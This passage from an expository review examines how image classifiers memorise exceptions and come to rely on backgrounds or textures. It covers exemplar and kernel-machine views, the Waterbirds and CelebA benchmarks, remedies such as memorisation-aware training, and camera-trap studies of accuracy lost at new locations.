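Both rows use the same stored pictures, so the pictures can't be why the model fails. It fails when the background has most of the weight. With equal weights, the chance of either answer is exactly 0.5. Raising the sensitivity to 10 makes the model in the first row almost certain to classify the cow as a camel. The prototype model gives the same answers because each animal has only one example, which is also its category's prototype.

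A larger memory doesn't change the pattern. Suppose the model stores 100 pictures in the proportions from the earlier example: 45 cows on grass, 5 cows on sand, 45 camels on sand and 5 camels on grass. With a weight of 0.9 on the background, its chance of answering "cow" for a new cow on sand is still only 0.19, although five stored pictures match perfectly. With the weights swapped, the chance is 0.92. The prototype model, which uses the average of each class, gives 0.13 and 0.92 for the same two weightings. Averaging therefore makes the model slightly worse when the background has too much weight, because most of the averaged cows are on grass.

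Guest and Love applied the same idea to photographs in *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*. They built memories of new categories from the numbers a deep network computes at different layers. The model sorted objects mostly by shape, as children do, when its memory used later layers, and by colour when it used earlier ones.

### Deep networks as comparers of examples

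Deep networks store weights, not pictures, so it isn't obvious that they compare new pictures with old ones. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) trained three networks of different depths on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. They then tested how often each network agreed with a nearest-neighbour rule (*k* = 30) applied to its representations of the training pictures. For the deepest network, the two gave the same label on nearly 100% of test pictures.

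When they trained the network on random labels, it stopped matching the nearest-neighbour rule on the test pictures. So the network behaved like a nearest-neighbour rule when it generalised well, the opposite of what premise 2 suggests. But this agreement doesn't prove that the network works by looking up neighbours, because two other simple classifiers, which draw straight boundaries between classes, also agreed with it very often. If a representation already places the cows together and well away from the camels, almost any sensible rule will give the same labels. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) reports that the two methods differ qualitatively, because a nearest-neighbour classifier is completely fixed by its data and settings, whereas it is unclear whether networks that start from different random weights learn similar functions.

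Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made a stronger claim. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, compared networks with kernel machines, which store training examples and add up their contributions to each new answer. A function called the kernel measures how similar the new case is to each stored one. His theorem is that a network's output for a new picture *x* is approximately

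*y* = Σ *a*ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b*

where the sum runs over the training pictures *x*ᵢ, and *b* is the output of the network before training. The argument follows the training procedure. Each training step changes the weights by an amount that is a sum of contributions, one from each training picture. Each contribution also changes the output for every other picture, and the change is larger when the two outputs respond to the same weights in the same way. K adds up this agreement over the whole of training, and *a*ᵢ reflects how strongly the loss was pushing on the output for picture *i*.

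Domingos concluded that deep networks effectively store a superposition of their training examples, which casts doubt on the idea that they discover new representations. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) examined how far the theorem supports this in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* The theorem requires infinitely small training steps, and steps of ordinary size introduce an error that grows with the squares of the step sizes. The *a*ᵢ also depend on the new picture, as Domingos acknowledged, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed. Courtois and colleagues point out that only the rate at which the output changes at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. In their experiments, networks extended simple patterns perfectly, but on the harder task of judging whether shapes are connected, they failed on cases too different from the training data.

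The theorem has a more basic limitation for premise 2, because it doesn't show which features a network has learned. It covers every model that learns by small enough steps down the loss, whether the model recognises cows by their shape or by the grass. The kernel also depends on the path the weights took during training, so training affects which pictures count as similar. As Domingos notes, two cases can be far apart in their raw numbers and close together under this kernel.

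Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, built a kernel machine that learns its own measure of similarity. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit the stored training examples using the current measure of similarity.
2. For each training example, calculate how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly, and average the results over all the examples.
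3. Give more weight to the features that change the output most, and fit the examples again.

*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives the machine's squared distance as (*x* − *x*′)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *x*′), where the matrix *M* plays the same role as the psychologists' attention weights. The machine achieved state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks that cover more than 150 tabular datasets. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) adds that kernel methods with a fixed similarity measure can provably need more examples than methods that learn features. So a system can store its examples and also learn features, and it performs better when it does both.

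Radhakrishnan and colleagues also presented evidence that fully connected networks weight features in much the same way. In one experiment, they trained two such networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, keeping the first layer of one fixed. Both fitted the training pictures equally well, but the network that could adjust its first layer came to rely on the pixels around the glasses and made far fewer mistakes on new faces. As in the cow example, fitting the training data did not determine which features a network used.

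The same process can also pick the wrong feature. The researchers added a small star to the corner of 1,000 pictures of trucks and planes, gold for trucks and black for planes, and the network learned to use only the star. Another network, which detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, relied on people's eyes. Its accuracy fell by 3.66 points when the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, but by 27.22 points when they did the same with the eyes.

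### Buckner's case that networks abstract

In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that layered networks turn examples into abstractions. The paper starts from a puzzle in John Locke's account of general ideas. Every triangle a person sees has a particular size and particular angles, which conflict with those of other triangles, so it is hard to see how anyone could form an idea of a triangle in general. George Berkeley and David Hume replied that people reason with particular triangles that stand in for the rest, which is close to the exemplar account. But this doesn't explain how people know which properties of the particular triangle to ignore.

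Buckner bases his answer on convolutional networks, the design behind most of the image classifiers discussed so far. These networks alternate two operations, convolution and pooling. Convolution applies the same small filter across the whole picture and responds wherever it finds a particular pattern, such as an edge at a given angle. Pooling takes a group of neighbouring responses and passes on only the strongest, so the next layer's input shows that an edge is present but not exactly where. After many rounds, pictures of a chair from the front and from behind can end up close together in the network's representation, even though they share few pixels. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. He notes that such networks found 50–70% of the chairs in a standard set of cluttered photographs, a task the roboticist Rodney Brooks had used as an example of what artificial intelligence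 could not do.

Buckner calls one representation more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require it to overcome. Abstraction is so defined as a matter of degree, and a network can be abstract in one respect but not in another. Pooling makes a network tolerate small changes in position, but it doesn't do the same for backgrounds, because the filters respond to grass as readily as to horns. If nearly every cow in the training data stands on grass, the network can classify those pictures correctly without learning to tolerate other backgrounds. Buckner's account is therefore good evidence that networks can learn general features from particular pictures, but those features may not belong to the object. He also limits his claim to one component of intelligence, and he doubts that such networks could discover mathematical properties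 unaided.

Buckner's later paper, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), discusses images that people have altered slightly to fool a network. Experiments have shown that these images often work because networks use real patterns that people can't see, which also predict the labels of new natural pictures. Many researchers had assumed that the networks were overfitting noise in their training data. A pattern can hold across a whole dataset and still be the wrong one to rely on. Buckner compares this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's problem of how to know which similarities among past cases will carry over to future ones.

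### Marcus's case for explicit rules

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise only near their training examples. In a 1998 article, he described experiments in which three-layer networks, forerunners of today's deep ones, generalised modestly but made systematic errors on simple problems far enough from the training data. He blamed what he calls the "localism" of training. A connection's weight changes according to the activity at its own two ends, so the weight of a connection from an input that is always zero never changes. For example, a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers ending in 0 learns nothing about copying a final 1.

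Marcus's alternative comes from his work with the psychologist Steven Pinker on the English past tense. They proposed that people handle irregular verbs, such as "sing", which becomes "sang", through a system based on similarity, and regular verbs through a rule that adds "-ed". The rule works even for a verb that resembles no other, as in Pinker's example "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Marcus thinks networks need such rules to cope with unusual cases.

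Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, devised a test of whether a learner uses a simple rule or overall similarity to past examples. The learner sees a green diamond with the made-up label "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", and then has to label a green circle. Colour and shape predict the labels equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner favours. If the learner also sees a purple diamond labelled "fep", it can work out that shape doesn't matter, and will answer "dax" if it looks for a simple rule. A learner that compares overall similarity remains undecided, because the purple diamond shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle.

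In a simple version of the task, Dasgupta and colleagues found that neural networks fell between a rule-based model and a purely similarity-based one, and larger networks were closer to the similarity-based model. Across all their tests, including text and images, they describe standard networks as "feature-biased and exemplar-based". This supports Marcus's view of how networks generalise, and explains why these networks may struggle with combinations of features missing from the training data.

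Learning rules would not necessarily solve the problem of the cow on the beach. "Grass means cow" is a simple rule based on one feature, and it fails there. An exemplar model that weights background and shape equally would at least be right half the time. Dasgupta and colleagues measure which feature a learner favours separately from whether it prefers rules or examples, because these are different properties. They also warn that a learner which applies one rule everywhere may overgeneralise when the data has a long tail of rare cases. Marcus's account of the past tense combines a rule with a memory for exceptions, so it doesn't support the idea that storing cases stops a learner from abstracting.

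His claim that networks fail far from their examples is more plausible, but it depends on how distance is measured. In the table above, the cow on sand is far from the stored cow under one set of weights and close to it under the other.

### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known experiment on which features networks use. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to four networks. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant.

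The researchers then replaced the textures in the ImageNet training pictures with the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained on these pictures, the same network design classified by shape 81% of the time. The design could learn either feature, and the training data determined which one it used.

Later work has cast doubt on how strong the preference for texture was. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the mixed pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background alone raised networks' shape scores.

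Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy each model kept. Without fine texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a grid of 36 tiles and shuffled them, which destroys local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The same network with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer design, kept 65%. On this evidence, the original ResNet-50 relied mainly on small parts of objects and much less on texture than Geirhos and colleagues had suggested.

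Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the mixed pictures were hard to recognise. The share of shape answers also doesn't show how often a model is right. A model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. With clearer pictures and a measure that accounts for accuracy, they measured ResNet-50's texture preference at 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older test. Two families of larger models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape.

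Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also lean towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that these models chose shape about 53% to 74% of the time on the older test. Changing only the wording of the question shifted one model's rate between 49% and 72%.

Texture and shape both belong to the object, so these results don't directly measure reliance on context. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) came closer by placing a picture of one object partly in front of a picture of another. Every model chose the object in front more often than the one behind, but usually by a small margin. For four of the models, the share was between 52% and 55%, compared with about 60% for people. Instructions to attend to one or the other had limited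 effect. Adding a few learned inputs to the part of the model that processes images raised the share to between 87% and 99% for this cue and for coarse versus fine detail, where instructions had reached at most 68% on the same models. The rest of the model stayed unchanged, so it had kept information about both objects. But the background here was a second object, which is much easier to ignore or attend to deliberately than the usual scenery around a cow.

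Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2021) suggest in *Feature blindness* that networks learn whichever feature best predicts the labels. They taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar objects that had several features, some more predictive than others. Networks always learned the most predictive one, even after earlier training had given them a preference for shape. People often ignored it and used overall shape or colour, and they failed to learn the task when both were missing. A network can therefore lose its preference for shape on a new task if another feature predicts the labels better.

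### Premise 2, corrected

As the critics state it, premise 2 is false. Exemplar models store every case and can still classify by core features, and kernel machines can store their examples while learning which features matter. But the critics are right that a classifier can do well in training without relying on the object, and the star on the trucks and planes is a clear case of this. A version that fits the evidence is:

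Training leads a classifier to use features that predict the labels in its data. If the context predicts those labels well, the classifier may compare pictures by their context and give core features too little weight. Storing examples does not by itself cause this.

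## How memorised exceptions let a classifier ignore the object

Memorising examples can interfere with learning core features when it is combined with a spurious correlation in the training data. Suppose a network has learned to label animals on grass as cows and animals on sand as camels, which is right for most of its training pictures. Only the few pictures that break this correlation still push it to learn the animal's shape. If the network memorises those pictures, its loss drops almost to zero, so training has little left to correct and the network may never come to rely on shape.

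In *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues proved in a simplified model that memorising exceptions can let a classifier ignore the object, and looked for signs of this in real networks. They compare the outcome with Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding extra orbits for the planets that didn't fit.

### The model and its theorem

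In the model, each picture has a label *y*, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and a background *a*, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the training data the two agree with probability ρ. In the test data they agree half the time, so the background gives no information about the animal. The picture itself is a list of *d* + 2 numbers, *x* = (*x*_y, γ*x*_a, ε):

- ***x*_y, the core feature.** This number depends only on the label and stands for the pixels of the animal.
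- **γ*x*_a, the spurious feature.** This number depends only on the background. The factor γ makes it larger, and training picks up a larger number sooner.
- **ε, the example-specific noise.** These are *d* random numbers with variance σ², unrelated to the animal or the background. They stand for irrelevant details that differ from one photograph to the next.

The classifier is linear. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Training minimises the usual loss plus a weight decay penalty of strength λ. The theorem describes what happens as the number of training pictures *n* grows without limit and λ shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that λ√*n* still grows. It also requires ρ to be above 0.501. Under these conditions the classifier gets every training picture right, and its answer ŷ for a new picture depends on the noise:

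1. **Without noise** (σ → 0), P(ŷ = *y*) → 1. The classifier uses the animal and labels new pictures correctly on any background.
2. **With noise** (σ stays above some fixed value, *d* ≫ log *n* and γ ≫ σ√(*d*/*m*), where *m* = ρ*n* is the number of pictures that fit the correlation), P(ŷ = *a*) → 1. The classifier answers "cow" for every new picture with grass and "camel" for every new picture with sand.

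The condition *d* ≫ log *n* means the noise in any two pictures has almost nothing in common, so the classifier can fit one picture through its noise without affecting its fit to the others. The condition on γ means the classifier learns the background faster than anything else.

The proof compares the score of a cow on sand with and without noise. The animal contributes *w*_y and the background subtracts γ*w*_a, where *w*_y and *w*_a are the weights on the two features. Without noise, nothing else affects the score, so a classifier that gets the training cows on sand right must have *w*_y at least as large as γ*w*_a, and it gets new cows on sand right too. With noise, each training picture also gets a bonus from its own noise, because the weights contain a small copy of every picture that training had to correct. This bonus can make up for a negative score from the other two features, in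 which case the classifier gets the training cows on sand right but labels a new one, which has no bonus, as a camel.

This shows that the classifier can rely on the background instead of the object, but proving the theorem also requires showing that it does. For that step, Bayat and colleagues use a result from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which assumes that minority examples make up less than a tenth of the training set. The theorem is therefore better supported for strong correlations than for the weak ones that its condition of ρ > 0.501 also allows.

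### A worked example with 1,000 pictures

If a training set has 500 pictures of cows and 500 of camels, with 90% of each on the usual ground, a rule that uses only the background gets 900 right and 100 wrong. A classifier that follows this rule and memorises the 100 exceptions has 100% training accuracy and a loss close to zero. But on 1,000 new pictures, with 250 for each pairing of animal and ground, its accuracy is 50%, because it gets all the usual pairings right and all the unusual ones wrong.

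A rule based on shape would have fitted all 1,000 training pictures without memorising any. Training misses it because of the size of the weights. When a linear classifier can fit all its training pictures, training with the usual loss moves it towards the classifier that gives every picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Let the shape be worth ±1 and the background ±5, and let the squares of each picture's noise numbers add up to 3,000. If the noise of different pictures doesn't overlap at all, one can solve for the smallest weights exactly:

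| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the shape | 1 | 0.125 |
| Weight on the background | 0 | 0.125 |
| Score of a new cow on grass | 1 | 0.75 |
| Score of a new cow on sand | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bonus for a training cow on grass | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bonus for a training cow on sand | 0 | 1.5 |

With noise, every training picture gets a score of exactly 1, and the squares of the weights add up to 0.125, compared with 1 for the classifier without noise. The classifier gives shape and background equal weights, but the background numbers are five times larger, so the background determines the label. This result depends heavily on the share of exceptions. If 400 of the 1,000 pictures broke the correlation, the weights would be about 0.24 on the shape and 0.03 on the background, and the classifier would label a new cow on sand correctly.

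Puli and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each and a background value of ±10 that had a 90% correlation with the label. The linear classifier fitted all its training examples, but on new ones it got about 90% right where the background matched the label and about 30% where it didn't. The classifier had fewer weights than examples, so this failure doesn't require an enormous model.

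### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers usually study the problem in real networks with two sets of photographs. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its 4,795 training pictures include 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 training pictures of celebrities' faces, which the classifier sorts into blond and not blond. Hair colour is correlated with gender, and blond men are the smallest group. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the pairing of class and context where the model does worst.

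Bayat and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. After ordinary training, it reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. On CelebA the figures were 95.6% and 47.2%, so the network did worse than random guessing on one group.

These results fit the theorem only in part. A classifier that always followed the background would get 0% on the worst group, yet the Waterbirds network got nearly three quarters of its worst group right, so it must have used the birds to some extent. The CelebA figure also depends heavily on the training settings. Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay, and their best combination reached 72.8%. They suggest that large values of both keep the scores from growing too large, which limits how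 far the network can treat exceptions separately.

### Why larger models can do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) had earlier connected the problem to model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They tried a common remedy, multiplying the loss on rare groups so that every group counts equally in training. This helped with a small network, and the smallest one they trained on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. As they widened the network, average accuracy improved, but worst-group accuracy fell below 40% once the network fitted every training picture. On Waterbirds, a small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while models large enough to fit every training picture reached at most 57.6%. Without the extra weight on rare groups, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

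Sagawa and colleagues explain this by models' tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. They made artificial data in which the core feature was much noisier than the spurious feature, which stands for the background. The background pointed to the wrong class in 300 of the 3,000 training examples, so a model that uses it has to memorise those 300. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise the examples in which noise makes that feature point to the wrong class, about 16% with their settings, or roughly 480. Using the background therefore requires less memorisation. When they balanced the groups or removed the background signal, larger models no longer did worse.

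They also proved a version of this for linear models. If no more than about one example in 2,000 breaks the correlation and the core feature is noisy enough, a sufficiently large model gets at most a third of its worst group right. A model with only the core and spurious features, trained with extra weight on rare groups, gets more than three quarters right. In Bayat and colleagues' proof, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so the failure doesn't require a noisy object, only a background that is easier to learn.

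Counting rare groups more heavily in training stops working when a model fits every training picture, because the model ends up as the same smallest-weights classifier however the groups are counted. Deleting pictures does change the outcome. Sagawa and colleagues threw away pictures at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large network trained on this part of CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about ten points better than the small network trained on all the pictures. The explanation predicts this, because the background rule saves little memorising when exceptions are as common as ordinary cases.

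### Evidence that networks memorise the exceptions

To see which Waterbirds pictures a network had memorised, Bayat and colleagues estimated each training picture's self-influence, meaning its effect on the network's prediction for that same picture. Self-influence is close to the memorisation score but uses the probability that the network gives the correct label. They used an approximation called TRAK because training thousands of networks would have taken too long. Minority examples, such as waterbirds on land, had higher self-influence than majority ones, as the theorem predicts. This doesn't show that memorising caused the errors, because a picture that is hard for any reason would also have high self-influence.

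Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred the Waterbirds training pictures and checked whether a fully trained network changed its answer. The answer changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups. Kumar attributes this to the network fitting exceptions through fine details of each picture, which the blur destroys. But blurring also removes much of the bird while leaving the background colours, so a network that combined bird and background features would give similar results without memorising anything. The experiment covers one dataset and one training run.

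In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for the memorised exceptions inside a ResNet-50. They ranked its units by how strongly the loss on each Waterbirds group responded to them, then switched off the top one, two or three. Training accuracy on a minority group shifted by up to 11.96 percentage points, compared with at most 2.15 points for the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the network had used these units to fit particular training pictures.

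The percentages make the effect look larger than it is. In the 184 training pictures of landbirds on water, 11.96% is 22 pictures, and 2.15% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water is 23. The network had also failed to memorise many of its exceptions. Before You and colleagues switched anything off, it correctly labelled only 47.83% of the training landbirds on water and 69.64% of the waterbirds on land. Their result is evidence that some units matter more for unusual pictures, but it is weaker evidence that a few units store all the exceptions.

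They also retrained the network alongside a copy of itself that lacked the top 0.01% of its units, and pushed the two to produce similar representations. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.87 points on Waterbirds and 10.77 on CelebA. This procedure also puts more emphasis on difficult pictures, so the gain can't be credited to the missing units alone.

### Training against memorised exceptions

Bayat and colleagues' own remedy, memorisation-aware training, uses the difference between pictures a network has trained on and pictures it hasn't. It has three steps:

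1. Train two networks, each on a random half of the training pictures, in a way that encourages both to rely on spurious features. For every picture, take the prediction of the network that did not train on it.
2. Convert these predictions into probabilities for each label, corrected for how often each predicted label goes with each true label.
3. Train the final classifier, adding the logarithm of these probabilities to its scores before computing the loss.

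For example, suppose the left-out network gives a cow on sand a 10% chance of being a cow, and a cow on grass a 90% chance. If the final classifier starts with equal scores for both labels, ordinary training gives both pictures a loss of 0.69. Adding the logarithms of the left-out network's probabilities to those scores changes the loss to 2.30 for the cow on sand and 0.11 for the cow on grass. The logarithms already account for the background rule, so the classifier would gain little by learning it again and can lower its loss much more by learning whatever distinguishes the animals on unusual ground. After training, it uses its own scores alone.

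Bayat and colleagues compared the method with several others. These results use group labels on a separate validation set to choose the settings:

| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO | 90.2% | 86.5% | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 94.2% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 82.0% |
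| Memorisation-aware training | 90.4% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 90.5% |

Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, also needs group labels for the training pictures. Automatic feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, with more weight on pictures that the network had predicted poorly. Memorisation-aware training did best on CelebA's worst group but not on Waterbirds. Without group labels, it reached 88.1% and 89.9% accuracy on the two worst groups, compared with 66.4% and 54.3% for ordinary training. It also lowered the self-influence of the minority examples to about the level of the other examples.

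Average accuracy fell by about seven points on Waterbirds and three on CelebA. Some loss is expected, because *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression (2025)* proves for a regression model that relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the training data.

Puli and colleagues changed the loss function instead. Under the usual loss, a larger correct score is always better, so training can produce a classifier that gives very high scores to cows on grass and barely positive ones to cows on sand. They proved that a linear classifier uses only the core feature if it has fewer weights than there are training pictures and must give every picture the same score on the correct side. Their new losses therefore penalise large scores, in one case by adding a multiple of the squared score to the usual loss. Across four such losses, worst-group accuracy ranged from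 75.9% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training, and from 79.4% to 82.8% on CelebA, compared with 72.8%.

Ordinary training can also do better on a well-chosen part of the data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show that early in training a network learns the background first if the background's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the share of pictures that fit the correlation. With a 90% correlation, the background only needs to be more than 1.25 times as strong. The researchers scored how hard the bird and the background in each picture were to learn, and used both scores to select 10% of the Waterbirds dataset. Ordinary training on that tenth raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points.

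According to *SAGE (2026)*, deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, reaches a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds. The frozen layers must therefore already have encoded enough information about the birds. *HSFM (2026)* likewise starts from the idea that the failure often lies in the decision rule on top of the features, not in a complete lack of useful features. So a classifier often ignores the object only in its final decision, and its earlier layers may have represented the object well.

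### Failures without memorised exceptions

A classifier can fail in unfamiliar contexts without memorising any exceptions. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, used a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no exceptions to memorise, because every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. A ResNet-50 classified 98.7% of new pictures correctly when the background matched the type of bird and 41.7% when it didn't. In the training set, a rule based on the background fit the labels as well as one based on the bird.

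Setpal and Liu use an outline of the object to train the network to ignore the background. They calculate how much each region of a picture adds to the score of the correct label compared with the other labels, and their loss penalises any contribution from the background, whichever label it favours. Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds rose to 73.3%, or 79.1% with a finer division of the picture into regions, while accuracy on matching ones fell to about 94%. The outline can be a rough one from another model, but the method doesn't extend naturally to vision transformers, a newer design that mixes information from all parts of the picture. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* changes the pictures instead of the loss.

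A classifier can rely on the background even when the data contains exceptions that it cannot memorise. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied a dataset with only four kinds of point, one for each pairing of two shapes with two backgrounds. On this dataset, the classifier with the smallest weights ignores the background, but training approaches it extremely slowly because the loss has less and less effect on the weights as the loss shrinks.

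If the background matches the label 90% of the time and has a value of ±1, we can calculate the weights exactly for an exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual one. The weight on the background rises early to about 1.1 and stays there, while the weight on the shape keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. The shape's weight is 6.4 after 1,000 units of time and 13.3 after a million, so a thousand times more training only halves the relative importance of the background. The classifier labels all four combinations of shape and background correctly throughout, but after 1,000 units, a conflicting background about six times stronger than in training would change its answer.

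Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew because it comes from the number of pictures in each group. To test it in networks, they made two versions of every picture, one with a line whose colour matched the label and one with a line whose colour didn't. They then duplicated the matching versions until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Although the copies added nothing new to memorise, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more easily misled when the line's colour changed.

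Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a geometric skew, which is closer to Bayat and colleagues' mechanism. Fitting more real pictures takes larger weights, because larger samples include harder cases. A classifier can therefore use the background for the majority and fit the few exceptions with small extra weights. If the weight vector needed to fit the exceptions alone is 4% as long as the one needed to fit all the pictures, their formula gives a background weight of at least 0.6. Changing the background then lowers a picture's score by 1.2 or more, enough to turn a score of 1 negative. They proved that linear classifiers in their class of simple tasks fail only through one of these skews, but expect real networks to fail in other ways too.

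### Good, bad and ugly memorising

The theorem seems to conflict with the long-tail theory, in which memorising rare pictures improves accuracy. Bayat and colleagues address this with a curve-fitting task. One number determines the true answer, the training answers contain random errors, and each example also has noise features of its own. The size of those features determines which kind of memorising takes place:

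- **Good** (noise size 0.0001). The model learns the true curve and uses the noise features to absorb the errors in the training answers. Its predictions for new examples still follow the curve.
- **Bad** (noise size 0.001). The noise features are large enough for the model to fit much of the data through them, so it learns the curve only in part.
- **Ugly** (no noise features). The model can fit the errors only by bending the curve to pass through every point, and its predictions for new examples are poor.

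The theorem shows that a classifier trained on data without noise learns to use the animal, but the proof assumes correct labels. In the ugly case, someone has labelled a cow "camel" and the picture has no details to memorise it by, so the classifier can fit the error only by distorting its rule.

Good and bad memorising can produce the same memorisation score. A cow on sand may score 0.75 because the network relied on the ground, and a cow of a rare breed may get the same score because nothing else in the training set looks like it. The long-tail theory applies to the rare breed, whose label the network can't work out from the other pictures. The network could have labelled the cow on sand from the hundreds of pictures of cows on grass if it had compared shapes. Memorising the cow on sand makes up for a poor choice of feature, and premise 2 is true of such cases.

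In Bayat and colleagues' linear model, the noise in each picture is unrelated to the noise in any other, so memorising an exception never helps with a new picture. But Feldman and Zhang's experiments showed that memorised photographs do help networks classify a few similar ones. A real network that memorises a landbird on a lake may therefore do better on other landbirds on lakes.

Memorising can create false links as well as hide them. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks (2022)* reports that adding an artificial pattern to one example in 60,000 could be enough for a network to associate the pattern with that example's class.

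None of the training methods above fully separates good memorising from bad. Memorisation-aware training raises the loss on any picture that the left-out network gets wrong, including mislabelled pictures and rare breeds as well as cows on sand. Researchers also know in advance which feature is spurious in Waterbirds and CelebA, and most of the reported gains rely on group labels to choose the settings. Bayat and colleagues leave it to future work to find out when memorising helps or harms.

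## How much accuracy is lost in unfamiliar contexts

A classifier that has learned to recognise the ground instead of the animal should lose accuracy when the ground changes. Premise 3 is that classifiers in general miss objects in unfamiliar contexts. Researchers have tested this by changing the place, the background, the pose or the neighbouring objects, and they nearly always find a loss of accuracy. The loss ranges from a few percentage points to more than fifty, and part of it often comes from something other than the context.

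### New cameras, same animals

Biologists use camera traps to photograph whatever warm or moving thing passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Beery and colleagues used these cameras to test how well a classifier recognises the same species in the same region against a new background. They picked 20 cameras at random in the American Southwest, with 57,868 pictures in 15 classes of animal. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 13,553 pictures that ten of the cameras had taken on even-numbered days. They then tested it on the same ten cameras' pictures from odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine cameras it had not been trained on.

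| What the classifier saw | Error at known cameras | Error at new cameras | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Only the animal, cropped along a hand-drawn box | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Cropped animals, counting a burst of pictures as correct if any one was | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

Cropping the images removed most of the background and halved the error at the new cameras. But the error there was still more than twice the error at known cameras, so the background is only part of the cause. The crops still include some scenery around the animal, and the cameras also differ in type, flash and orientation.

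Beery and colleagues found a similar mix of species at the known and the new cameras, so a different mix probably does not account for the loss. A shortage of pictures does not fully explain it either. When they trained the network on a quarter, half and all of the pictures from each known camera, it correctly labelled 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% of the cropped animals at the new cameras. They also estimated that a species needs 500 training pictures to reach a certain error at known cameras and 10,000 to reach the same error at new ones, although their fitted lines explain only about a quarter of the variation in the data.

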